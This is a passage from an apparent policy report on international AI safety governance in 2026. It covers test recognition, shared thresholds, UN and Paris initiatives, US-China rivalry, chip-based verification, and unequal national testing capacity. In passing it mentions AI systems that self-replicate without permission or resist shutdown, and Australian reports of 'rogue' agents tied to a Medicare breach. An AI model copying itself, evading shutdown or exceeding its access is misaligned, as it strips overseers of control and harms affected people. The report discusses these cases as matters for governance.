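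If all five states could test at the same time, and the four checks could also run together, the wait would be six weeks without recognition and seven with it, so the developer would gain nothing. The states would still save a lot of work, since five full tests take a team 30 weeks in total and the shared arrangement takes 10. Recognition is therefore most valuable to governments with few testers.

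Every state could repeat the first tester's error. Suppose each full test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If five states run independent full tests, the chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If four of them only read the first tester's report, that chance is 20 per cent, and all five would approve the model because of the same error. If each of the four instead runs a one-week check with an independent one in four chance of catching the error, the error gets past all four about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴), so the overall chance of missing the ability is about 6 per cent.

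Separate tests are less independent than this calculation assumes. A fault in a shared set of tasks can affect every institute that uses it. For example, the misnamed file in the international network's hacking tests could have misled any institute that used it. The four checking states would do better to try something the first tester didn't, such as another way of breaking the model's safeguards, than to reread the same logs.

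Aviation shows the risk of relying on another country's regulator. European officials largely accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, they carried out their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

If developers can choose which state tests a model first, they have a reason to pick the most lenient one, whose standard then becomes everyone's. The host state's institute usually has the best access and the most relevant secret knowledge, but its government also gains most from the developer's success. States could take turns testing first, and each could keep the right to reopen a test and suspend the model on its own territory.

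Britain and Canada have taken a small step in this direction. In October 2026 they renewed a 2024 partnership, in a statement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). They plan to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Recognising a security practice does not go as far as accepting another government's verdict on a model, and neither country promised to drop a test because the other had already done it.

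The two governments also agreed to exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, which could let them share evidence that they can't publish. Their other plans are more tentative. In 2024, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, they agreed to make arrangements for secondments and to share computing resources. The 2026 text describes them as "exploring staff exchanges", which suggests that the secondments haven't gone far.

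### Thresholds that several governments share

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which agreed duties begin. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power instead, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one, although its abilities are the same in both places.

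The EU law also has something closer to a capability threshold. The underlying test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model even if it is below the computing limit. But the capability threshold rises as the best models improve, so older models can drop below it while remaining just as dangerous.

To share a threshold, governments have to agree on exactly what they measure. Suppose they set the threshold at three or more successful break-ins to a simulated company network. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts would cross the threshold about 32 per cent of the time if testers gave it ten attempts, and about 79 per cent of the time with twenty. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of attempts along with the other test settings.

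They also have to agree on who decides. Suppose five institutes test a model separately and their errors are independent. Each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Rule for declaring the threshold crossed | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one institute is enough | 0.03% | 23% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 0.1% |
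| All five have to agree | 67% | Almost none |

Unanimity is the usual rule in diplomacy, but here it is by far the worst at catching danger. A majority rule does well at both catching danger and avoiding false alarms, but only if the institutes' errors are independent. A host state would probably want a veto over findings about its own companies. If it got one, it would in effect set its own threshold for the models that worry other countries most, in place of the common one.

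Third, governments need to agree on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the only result is a meeting, they may be negotiating about a model that people are already using. At least one duty should therefore start automatically. For instance, the developer could be required to secure the weights and delay the release for 30 days while governments decide whether to do more.

### Rules that only some states adopt

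A threshold also has to cover enough of the market. Suppose complying with a safety law costs a developer $60 million a year, and moving to another country costs $100 million once. If the law applies only to developers based in the country, the developer recovers the cost of moving in under two years. If it applies to every model sold there, the developer gains nothing by moving, because it must still comply or stop selling there.

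Small countries can gain bargaining power by matching their rules. If a developer earns $10 million a year in each of eight countries, and complying with a law costs $60 million, the developer will withdraw from a country that adopts the law alone. If all eight adopt the same law, the developer will comply to keep earning $80 million a year. If they adopt eight different laws that each cost $60 million, it will withdraw from all eight.

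The same arithmetic shows how regulatory arbitrage weakens such a law. Suppose three of the eight countries drop the law in the hope of attracting data centres. The other five are together worth $50 million to the developer, less than the cost of complying, so it can leave them rather than comply. Each of the five then has a reason to drop the law too. Members could discourage the first departures by refusing models from countries that leave, but each would still have to trust the others to take part, as Barrett and Dannenberg found for trade penalties generally.

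Frontier developers depend on engineers, chips and investors in a few places, so they can't easily relocate, but they can more easily delay a launch. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised questions. Such delays put pressure on lawmakers even if no company relocates. And a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing can ignore how much a market is worth.

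### The Call for Control and the red lines

The most ambitious recent proposal from governments is the one that Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
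2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave much the same reason for signing as the Bletchley signatories had in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

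Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement. Other leaders can still sign it. When Britain and Canada listed their recent work on AI security in October, they mentioned the Canadian prime minister's signature but no British one.

The first demand is hard to meet without the two main host states, because only a government can make a test mandatory and the governments that signed have little direct authority over most frontier developers. They do have influence as customers, especially if the EU acts with them. But the call doesn't commit them to any law or define a threshold, and its promise to "explore creating" an institution is easy to keep.

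A campaign outside government had asked for more a year earlier. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, managed by the non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society, appeared in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its examples of what to prohibit include AI systems that copy themselves without permission, AI control of nuclear weapons, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down.

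The organisers don't endorse any particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to define the lines together. Gizmodo objected that this leaves the hard part to governments, and the wording of the examples supports the objection. One example would prohibit AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. A good AI chemistry tutor might do that to some extent, so a regulator would need a threshold before it could enforce the ban.

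By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a set of red lines. The organisers' own timetable was always slower than their headline demand. For the end of 2026 they proposed only a UN resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. They also held six workshops in five countries, and they say the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Agreement on which subjects are dangerous is useful but modest progress, because the dispute is mostly about where to draw the line within each.

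According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the governments and companies that signed the Paris text of 9 November promised a common framework for evaluating models, building on the work of the safety institutes' network. They also said they would study a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Executives from seven companies took part in the meeting, but ten companies signed.

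Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign, although the US treasury secretary had joined the discussion. CeSIA criticised the text as too weak. Five of the six countries that signed had already signed the Call for Control: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Paris Call brought in more companies but only one new government, France.

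### One central body or many

The Call for Control would add an institution to a field that already includes the safety institutes' network, two scientific assessments, the UN's Global Dialogue, the summits and a growing number of agreements between pairs of countries. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* examined the case for centralisation in 2020, before most of these bodies existed. Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as putting an issue under a single umbrella authority, and they treat it as a matter of degree. For example, trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas environmental issues are spread across hundreds of separate agreements.

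One argument for a central body is that separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. States took decades to correct this by amending the protocol. AI bodies could make similar mistakes. For instance, a privacy authority might tell developers to quickly delete user logs that a safety authority needs to investigate an incident.

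Taking part in a central body also takes fewer resources than maintaining separate agreements with each country. At least five of the ten possible pairs among Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway have agreements on AI safety or security. Britain has one with each of the other four. Its agreement with Germany covers research, testing and standards, as described in Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Australia and Canada also have an agreement, under which the Australian government plans joint research and support for common guidelines on evaluation.

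If 20 countries each made a separate agreement with every other, there would be 190 agreements. If each agreement took one official on each side a month a year, together they would take 380 months of work a year, or about 32 full-time staff. One shared body that took a month of each country's time a year would take 20 months. Rich countries can supply the extra staff for separate agreements, but small countries and charities can't attend every meeting.

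The main arguments against centralisation are delay and rigidity. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in 1947, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The later round also covered many other subjects, so the number of parties doesn't explain the whole difference. Once a central body exists, lobbyists can concentrate on it, and if it works badly it can hinder better ones. Governments also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. In 2015 they weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

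When there are many international bodies, governments can choose among them, which can help or do harm. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and won a treaty elsewhere. But rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one organisation to another, and finally to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. The strongest states usually gain most from this freedom, and in AI those are the host states.

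*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes less than a world AI agency, though it is sometimes read as the opposing case for one. It describes four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. It leaves open whether these should be new bodies or extensions of existing ones. In its account, harmonising national rules requires common standards and help in applying them, while managing rivalry between states also requires monitoring and perhaps control over inputs such as chips.

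This makes the dispute easier to settle, because different bodies can handle different functions. The UN's scientific panel already does much of what the commission would do, and small groups of institutes can revise test methods faster than a universal body could. Centralizing matters more for the definition of a serious incident or a register of thresholds, because a second version would cause confusion.

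Cihon and colleagues suggest watching three things before centralising further: whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps. By the end of 2026, the statements on frontier AI had few open contradictions, and there was some coordination. The Paris signatories built on the institutes' network, and in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway undertook on 12 November to promote "more complementary and interoperable" governance.

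The existing bodies do worst on the third count, since none of them has produced a threshold that binds both main host states. A new central body might not produce one either, because the obstacle may be the rivalry between those states, which a different structure would not remove. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists among its contributions while calling for a system centred on the UN. If the United States did not join, the organisation would add one more body to a fragmented field.

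### The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the institution proposed in the Call for Control to the IAEA, A News reported. The organisers of the red-lines campaign use the same model. The comparison is fair for some of the work, because an AI institution could, like the IAEA, publish safety standards, train inspectors from countries that have few, and receive notices of accidents.

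The IAEA and an AI counterpart would differ most in what they measure. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that nobody can rule out a bomb, and any laboratory can weigh plutonium consistently, but a model's test score depends on the prompts, the tools and the testers' skill. Plutonium is also scarce and hard to make, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Computer chips are a closer parallel, since they are physical and few companies make the best ones, but the same chips also run harmless programs.

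An AI agency would also need to focus on different states from those that nuclear inspectors focus on. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such general duty and open only the sites they choose. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect Kenya and Norway thoroughly but hardly inspect the United States and China, the states it would most need to inspect to reduce the risk from frontier models.

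The IAEA can't punish a state that breaks the rules. It can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The agency also took a long time to become as effective as it is. States founded it in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and strengthened its inspections only in the 1990s, after it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors.

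The IAEA is therefore a less reassuring precedent for verification than for the other two functions in the Call for Control, setting standards and convening states. Those two are easier to start with, because an institution could do both before any state had agreed to let inspectors in.

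## Rivalry, secrecy and the checking of compliance

No new institution can make the United States and China accept limits they don't want. Both would suffer in an AI catastrophe, so an agreement that made one less likely could benefit both. Rivals still refuse such agreements, sometimes because of relative gains, meaning that a government objects to its rival benefiting more than it does itself. A government may also fear that its rival will cheat, or believe that whoever leads in AI at the right moment will win nearly everything. These motives look alike from outside because each leads to a refusal to slow down, but a remedy for one may not address the others.

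### Three reasons to refuse a good agreement

In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed states' concern for relative gains as a formula. A state values an agreement at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much it minds the difference. Suppose an AI agreement would bring gains of 5 to the United States and 8 to China. If k is 1, the United States values the agreement at 2 (5 − 3) and signs. If k is 2, it values the agreement at −1 (5 − 6) and refuses, although it would gain 5 by signing.

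The United States in the example wants better terms and doesn't expect China to cheat, so inspectors can't solve this problem. If China paid more of the running costs, so that the gains became 6 and 7, the United States would value the agreement at 4.

Even a government that does not fully trust its rival can accept some risk of cheating if it would find out soon enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The follower initially owes about 81 per cent of its progress to what it picks up from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to pick up, so a follower that kept going in secret would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and after two years the follower would need less than six months.

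More monitoring can deter this, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, they reach that point after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast, but the mechanism would affect any agreement that froze the models but let the chip supply grow. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the two countries pause for five years, nearly twice as long as the pause in Gan's example when monitoring costs half as much.

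A country's belief that it has a decisive lead is harder to deal with. Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 100, the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning and China 40 per cent, and an agreement would give each country 50. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize, racing is worth 51 to the United States (0.85 × 60) and only 34 to China. Because 51 is more than 50, the United States would refuse the agreement even if it were certain that China would keep every promise.

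At a 20 per cent risk, racing would be worth 48 to the United States, so it would sign. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change its decision. A larger share for the leader, such as 55 to 45, could also change it, but nobody knows how to divide an advantage that may consist of being first. A third option is to agree on matters that don't affect who is ahead.

### The United States and China in 2026

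Trump's public statements best fit the belief in a decisive lead. Before the Washington summit in September, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). CBS News reported that he said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and accused China of wanting to stop American progress because China was behind. In the example above, the country that is behind does have more to gain from a limit.

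By November his tone had softened. In an interview after the midterm elections, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with China, but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's term for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A government that believed the second statement would accept only guardrails that did not reduce its lead.

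Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. The Los Angeles Times cites a US official who saw growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. That concern may be real, but a country that is behind in AI would favour restraint anyway. A better test of the concern would be whether China accepted limits on its own developers and let foreigners check compliance.

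The two governments have confirmed some of their reported agreements more fully than others. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that in 2024 the White House and an official Chinese summary both recorded that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the American announcement of the 2026 dialogue on AI risks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's. For the November meeting, the Chinese column below relies on Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and on the Chinese readout described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

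| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024 | White House statement | Official summary with the same point |
| Dialogue on AI risks, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Confirmed by the commerce ministry |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent, in a television interview | Only a general call for human control of AI |
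| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump, to reporters | A pledge of greater cooperation on AI |

The military understanding therefore rests on the word of one government, which described it in two ways. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

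Even so, someone who believes in a decisive lead can accept this agreement. Bessent himself said it had nothing to do with competition, and neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The agreement's weak point is the pressure to decide quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations. A human who approves every recommendation within two seconds isn't really making the decision, despite being involved in it.

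Chips are a much more direct part of the contest. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

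The two governments also disagree about distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in private talks as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

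Both disputes are about relative gains, because each affects how quickly China can catch up. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research or reducing what it learns from the leader gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American restrictions could therefore make a pause easier for the United States to accept. But they would make it less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stay behind, so China would probably ask for chips in return.

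The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, where such a bargain would be possible, but a tariff dispute could also stall the AI talks. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that easier deals could build trust. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a second AI dialogue for 27 November.

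### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Sharing evidence of an AI danger can increase the danger, whereas exchanging climate measurements doesn't help anyone to pollute. The log of a successful hacking test also serves as instructions for an attack, and even a score on its own can help a criminal choose a model.

Rival governments also have reason to keep their AI tests secret, because the tests can reveal sensitive knowledge. A good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon concentrates on the steps that experts find hardest, so its questions show what a government's experts know. In cybersecurity, a test built on unpublished software flaws would reveal which flaws an intelligence agency had found. Withholding a result can also reveal information, because a rival that saw scores for every model but one could guess which model to examine.

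Whether a model is open-weight or closed also affects who can test it in private. A developer can usually read the questions that testers send to a closed model, but not the questions they put to an open-weight model running on the testers' own machines. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can test them in private, but Chinese officials can't do the same with the leading American models. If the United States gave Chinese officials generous access for testing, it would also give them the outputs needed for distillation.

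*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks of cooperating on them, such as advancing a harmful capability, leaking sensitive information, and giving a partner an opportunity to do harm. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities are among the riskier subjects because they can involve national security information. Bucknall and colleagues thought that verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation.

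Sharing protocols is a sensible place to start, since a protocol for running a test or recording its results reveals very little. Bessent's plans for the US-China dialogue are similar. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, which wouldn't require either to share its results.

If two governments share only methods, neither learns how dangerous the other's models are. They could go a little further by each testing its own models on secret tasks and telling the other only whether each model had crossed an agreed threshold. Joint practice on harmless tasks would show each government that the other's testers were competent, but not that they were reporting the results of the secret tasks honestly.

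### Five ways to check compliance

Verification means checking that a state or company does what it has promised, without relying on its word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to confirm both that each country's account of how it uses its AI chips is true and that it isn't using other chips in secret. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which includes frontier training but excludes most smaller users.

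| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions between a state's account and other records | Anything left out that no other record mentions | Usable now, but weak alone |
| Data-centre inspection | Forbidden work or missing chips at known sites | Secret sites | Basic visits possible now; access terms still to negotiate |
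| Hardware monitoring | Large runs that don't match the declaration; newly made chips that go astray | Smuggled, older or tampered chips | Some parts exist, but the strongest versions need more research |
| Third-party audit | False claims about training or test results | Models and records kept from the auditor | In limited use at companies; technical checks of training still in development |
| Whistleblower protection | Deliberate deception and secret sites | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Needs no new technology |

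Declarations don't reveal cheating on their own, but they give the other methods something to check. If a state declares 50,000 chips at a site and the site's electricity use suggests 80,000, inspectors can ask about the difference. A state that has signed a false declaration also can't easily explain the undeclared chips as a misunderstanding.

Inspectors can count chips, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use at declared sites, but states will worry about what else inspectors might see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military installations. This would be fairly cheap for new sites, but it can't help with military AI, because the sensitive work is what inspectors would want to see.

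Hardware monitoring could reveal more with fewer visits. One version uses security features inside a chip to log what the chip does. Another attaches devices to the outside, either to read the data passing between chips or to measure how much power the chips use. External devices can be added to existing equipment, whereas the first version might require replacing chips that are not secure enough. Each side would also have to trust the hardware, and China has little reason to trust a security feature that an American company designed. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both versions until researchers solve the remaining problems. Tracking chips through software updates is weaker still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that owners can decline to install the updates.

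New chips are much easier to track than old ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the measures in eight proposed agreements and found that few companies make the essential parts. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies supply the fast memory. Inspectors at those companies could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

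Nobody has a full list of the chips already in use. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings that hold only 15 per cent of them. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million chips with no known owner could fill about a hundred sites of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

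An auditor can check claims that can't be checked by counting chips, for example by rerunning part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the declared result. This is still difficult, partly because repeating a model's calculations doesn't always give identical results. The nearest existing practice is METR's reviews of Anthropic, which the company invited. An auditor sent to a laboratory in a rival country would face much stronger suspicion and would be a likely target for both countries' intelligence agencies.

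Whistleblowers can report a site that satellites and auditors miss. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. But a state that ran such a project would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the true figures could be far lower. Legal protection at home means little to someone reporting their own government, so they would need a safe way to reach another country.

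Baker and colleagues recommend using several largely independent methods together, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. Their speed also matters. In Gan's main example, the pause fails once the follower could catch up in less than about seven months, so an inspection that took eight months to expose cheating would come too late.

Gan counts only the money and other resources that monitoring takes. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, which is one reason arms control is rare. That risk could be high for AI, because an inspector might learn how a model works or where an enemy should strike.

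Some promises are easier to check than others with the available methods. Compliance with a limit on very large training runs can already be partly checked. A ban on distillation would be much harder to enforce, since a company can spread its requests over many accounts. Nobody outside a military command can easily confirm that a human made a decision. Proof that a state has obeyed a technical rule also doesn't show that the rule made anyone safer.

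### Allies and the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains.

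The signatories promised to jointly protect sensitive technologies, including the materials and know-how behind AI chips, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. They didn't agree to test models or limit what models can do. The declaration is mostly about de-risking in the trade sense of protecting supplies from a rival.

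Allies can cooperate more easily than rivals. South Korea feels far less threatened when Japan's chip industry grows than the United States does when China's grows, so relative gains matter less between allies. Allies can also share secret evidence through existing channels. But most of the signatories have no frontier developer, and even perfect cooperation among them would leave Chinese models outside any common rule.

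The declaration doesn't name China, and the US State Department has said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any one country. But China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Xi and Trump nevertheless met three days later and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. The declaration didn't stop the talks, though they were also easy to continue because they produced no limits.

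The Cold War gives some reason to think that governments can work with allies to restrict a rival's access to technology and still reach agreements with that rival. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. During those years the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties, including one in 1987 that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. But the Soviet Union could build its missiles without Western parts. China still depends on foreign chips for much of its AI, so it has more reason to see an alliance over chip supplies as an attack on the technology under negotiation.

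The alliance could help with verification, because its members include the home countries of all three makers of fast memory. Anews reported that an American official expected the Netherlands, home of ASML, to be among the next countries to sign. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not among the ten signatories. If the members kept a common register of new chips, it could later help verify an agreement with China. The same controls also push China to make its own chips, and Bessent has noted that it is ordering few H200s while it tries to do so. The allies' register would not cover chips from a purely Chinese supply chain.

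Whether cooperation among allies helps or hinders an agreement with China depends on whether the restrictions on chip exports are negotiable. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower ones. China would then get chips in exchange for accepting inspections. This bargain would address both China's concern about relative gains and American fears of cheating. The United States would have to give up part of its lead, however, and Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports.

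## Unequal capacity and different priorities

Cooperation on AI safety can also fail between friendly governments. Some can't produce evidence about AI models or check other governments' evidence, and some think other AI problems are more urgent. Money and training can make up for a shortage of testers, but they don't change which problems a government wants to work on.

### Britain's institute and Australia's

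Britain and Australia are close allies with very different safety institutes. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The source doesn't give a period for the spending, but if the money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

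The Australian figures below come from ministerial briefings in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) and from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The other British figures come from AISI.

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £240 million over four years, before the extra £120 million | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year |
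| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Four teams, one of them for technical evaluation |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion | In-house testing of frontier models planned from April 2026 |
| Access to models | Access to leading models before release | Memorandums of understanding with frontier developers |

*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts Britain's original allocation at about A$460 million. That is roughly 15 times Australia's, or six times as much per resident. But Britain is the exception, since Canada's institute gets only about A$10 million a year and Singapore's about A$11 million. Australia's institute started especially small, with A$3.5 million in its first financial year (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*). Tim Ayres, the minister responsible,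 told senators that it would get "stronger and better over time".

According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the Australian government wants frontier developers to accept independent evaluation and expects its AI safety institute to supply technical expertise to a new regulator. The institute has no statutory powers.

AISI warned in July that low-budget tests may understate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agent that fails after an hour of computing might succeed after a day, and a well-funded attacker would let it keep running. More computing barely helped in the institutes' 2025 hacking tests, but newer agents can work productively for much longer.

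### Relying on someone else's tests

A government that can't test a model has to trust the developer, trust the host state or refuse the model. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous and the host state's institute detects eight of them. If it warns other governments about all eight, the remaining 92 models include two dangerous ones. If it withholds four of those warnings, perhaps to protect intelligence or a national company, 96 models come without a warning and six of them are dangerous. A model without a warning is then almost three times as likely to be dangerous, and a government without testers can't detect the increase.

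Even a rich ally like Australia can be in this position. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agency was learning about misbehaving agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*. At another hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

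Bradshaw's agency can use the most advanced models only through a digital connection with the United States. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the inquiry describes how Australian researchers and companies briefly lost access in June 2026, when American export controls restricted the leading models to US nationals. An institute that lost access in this way couldn't repeat an American test even if it had the staff.

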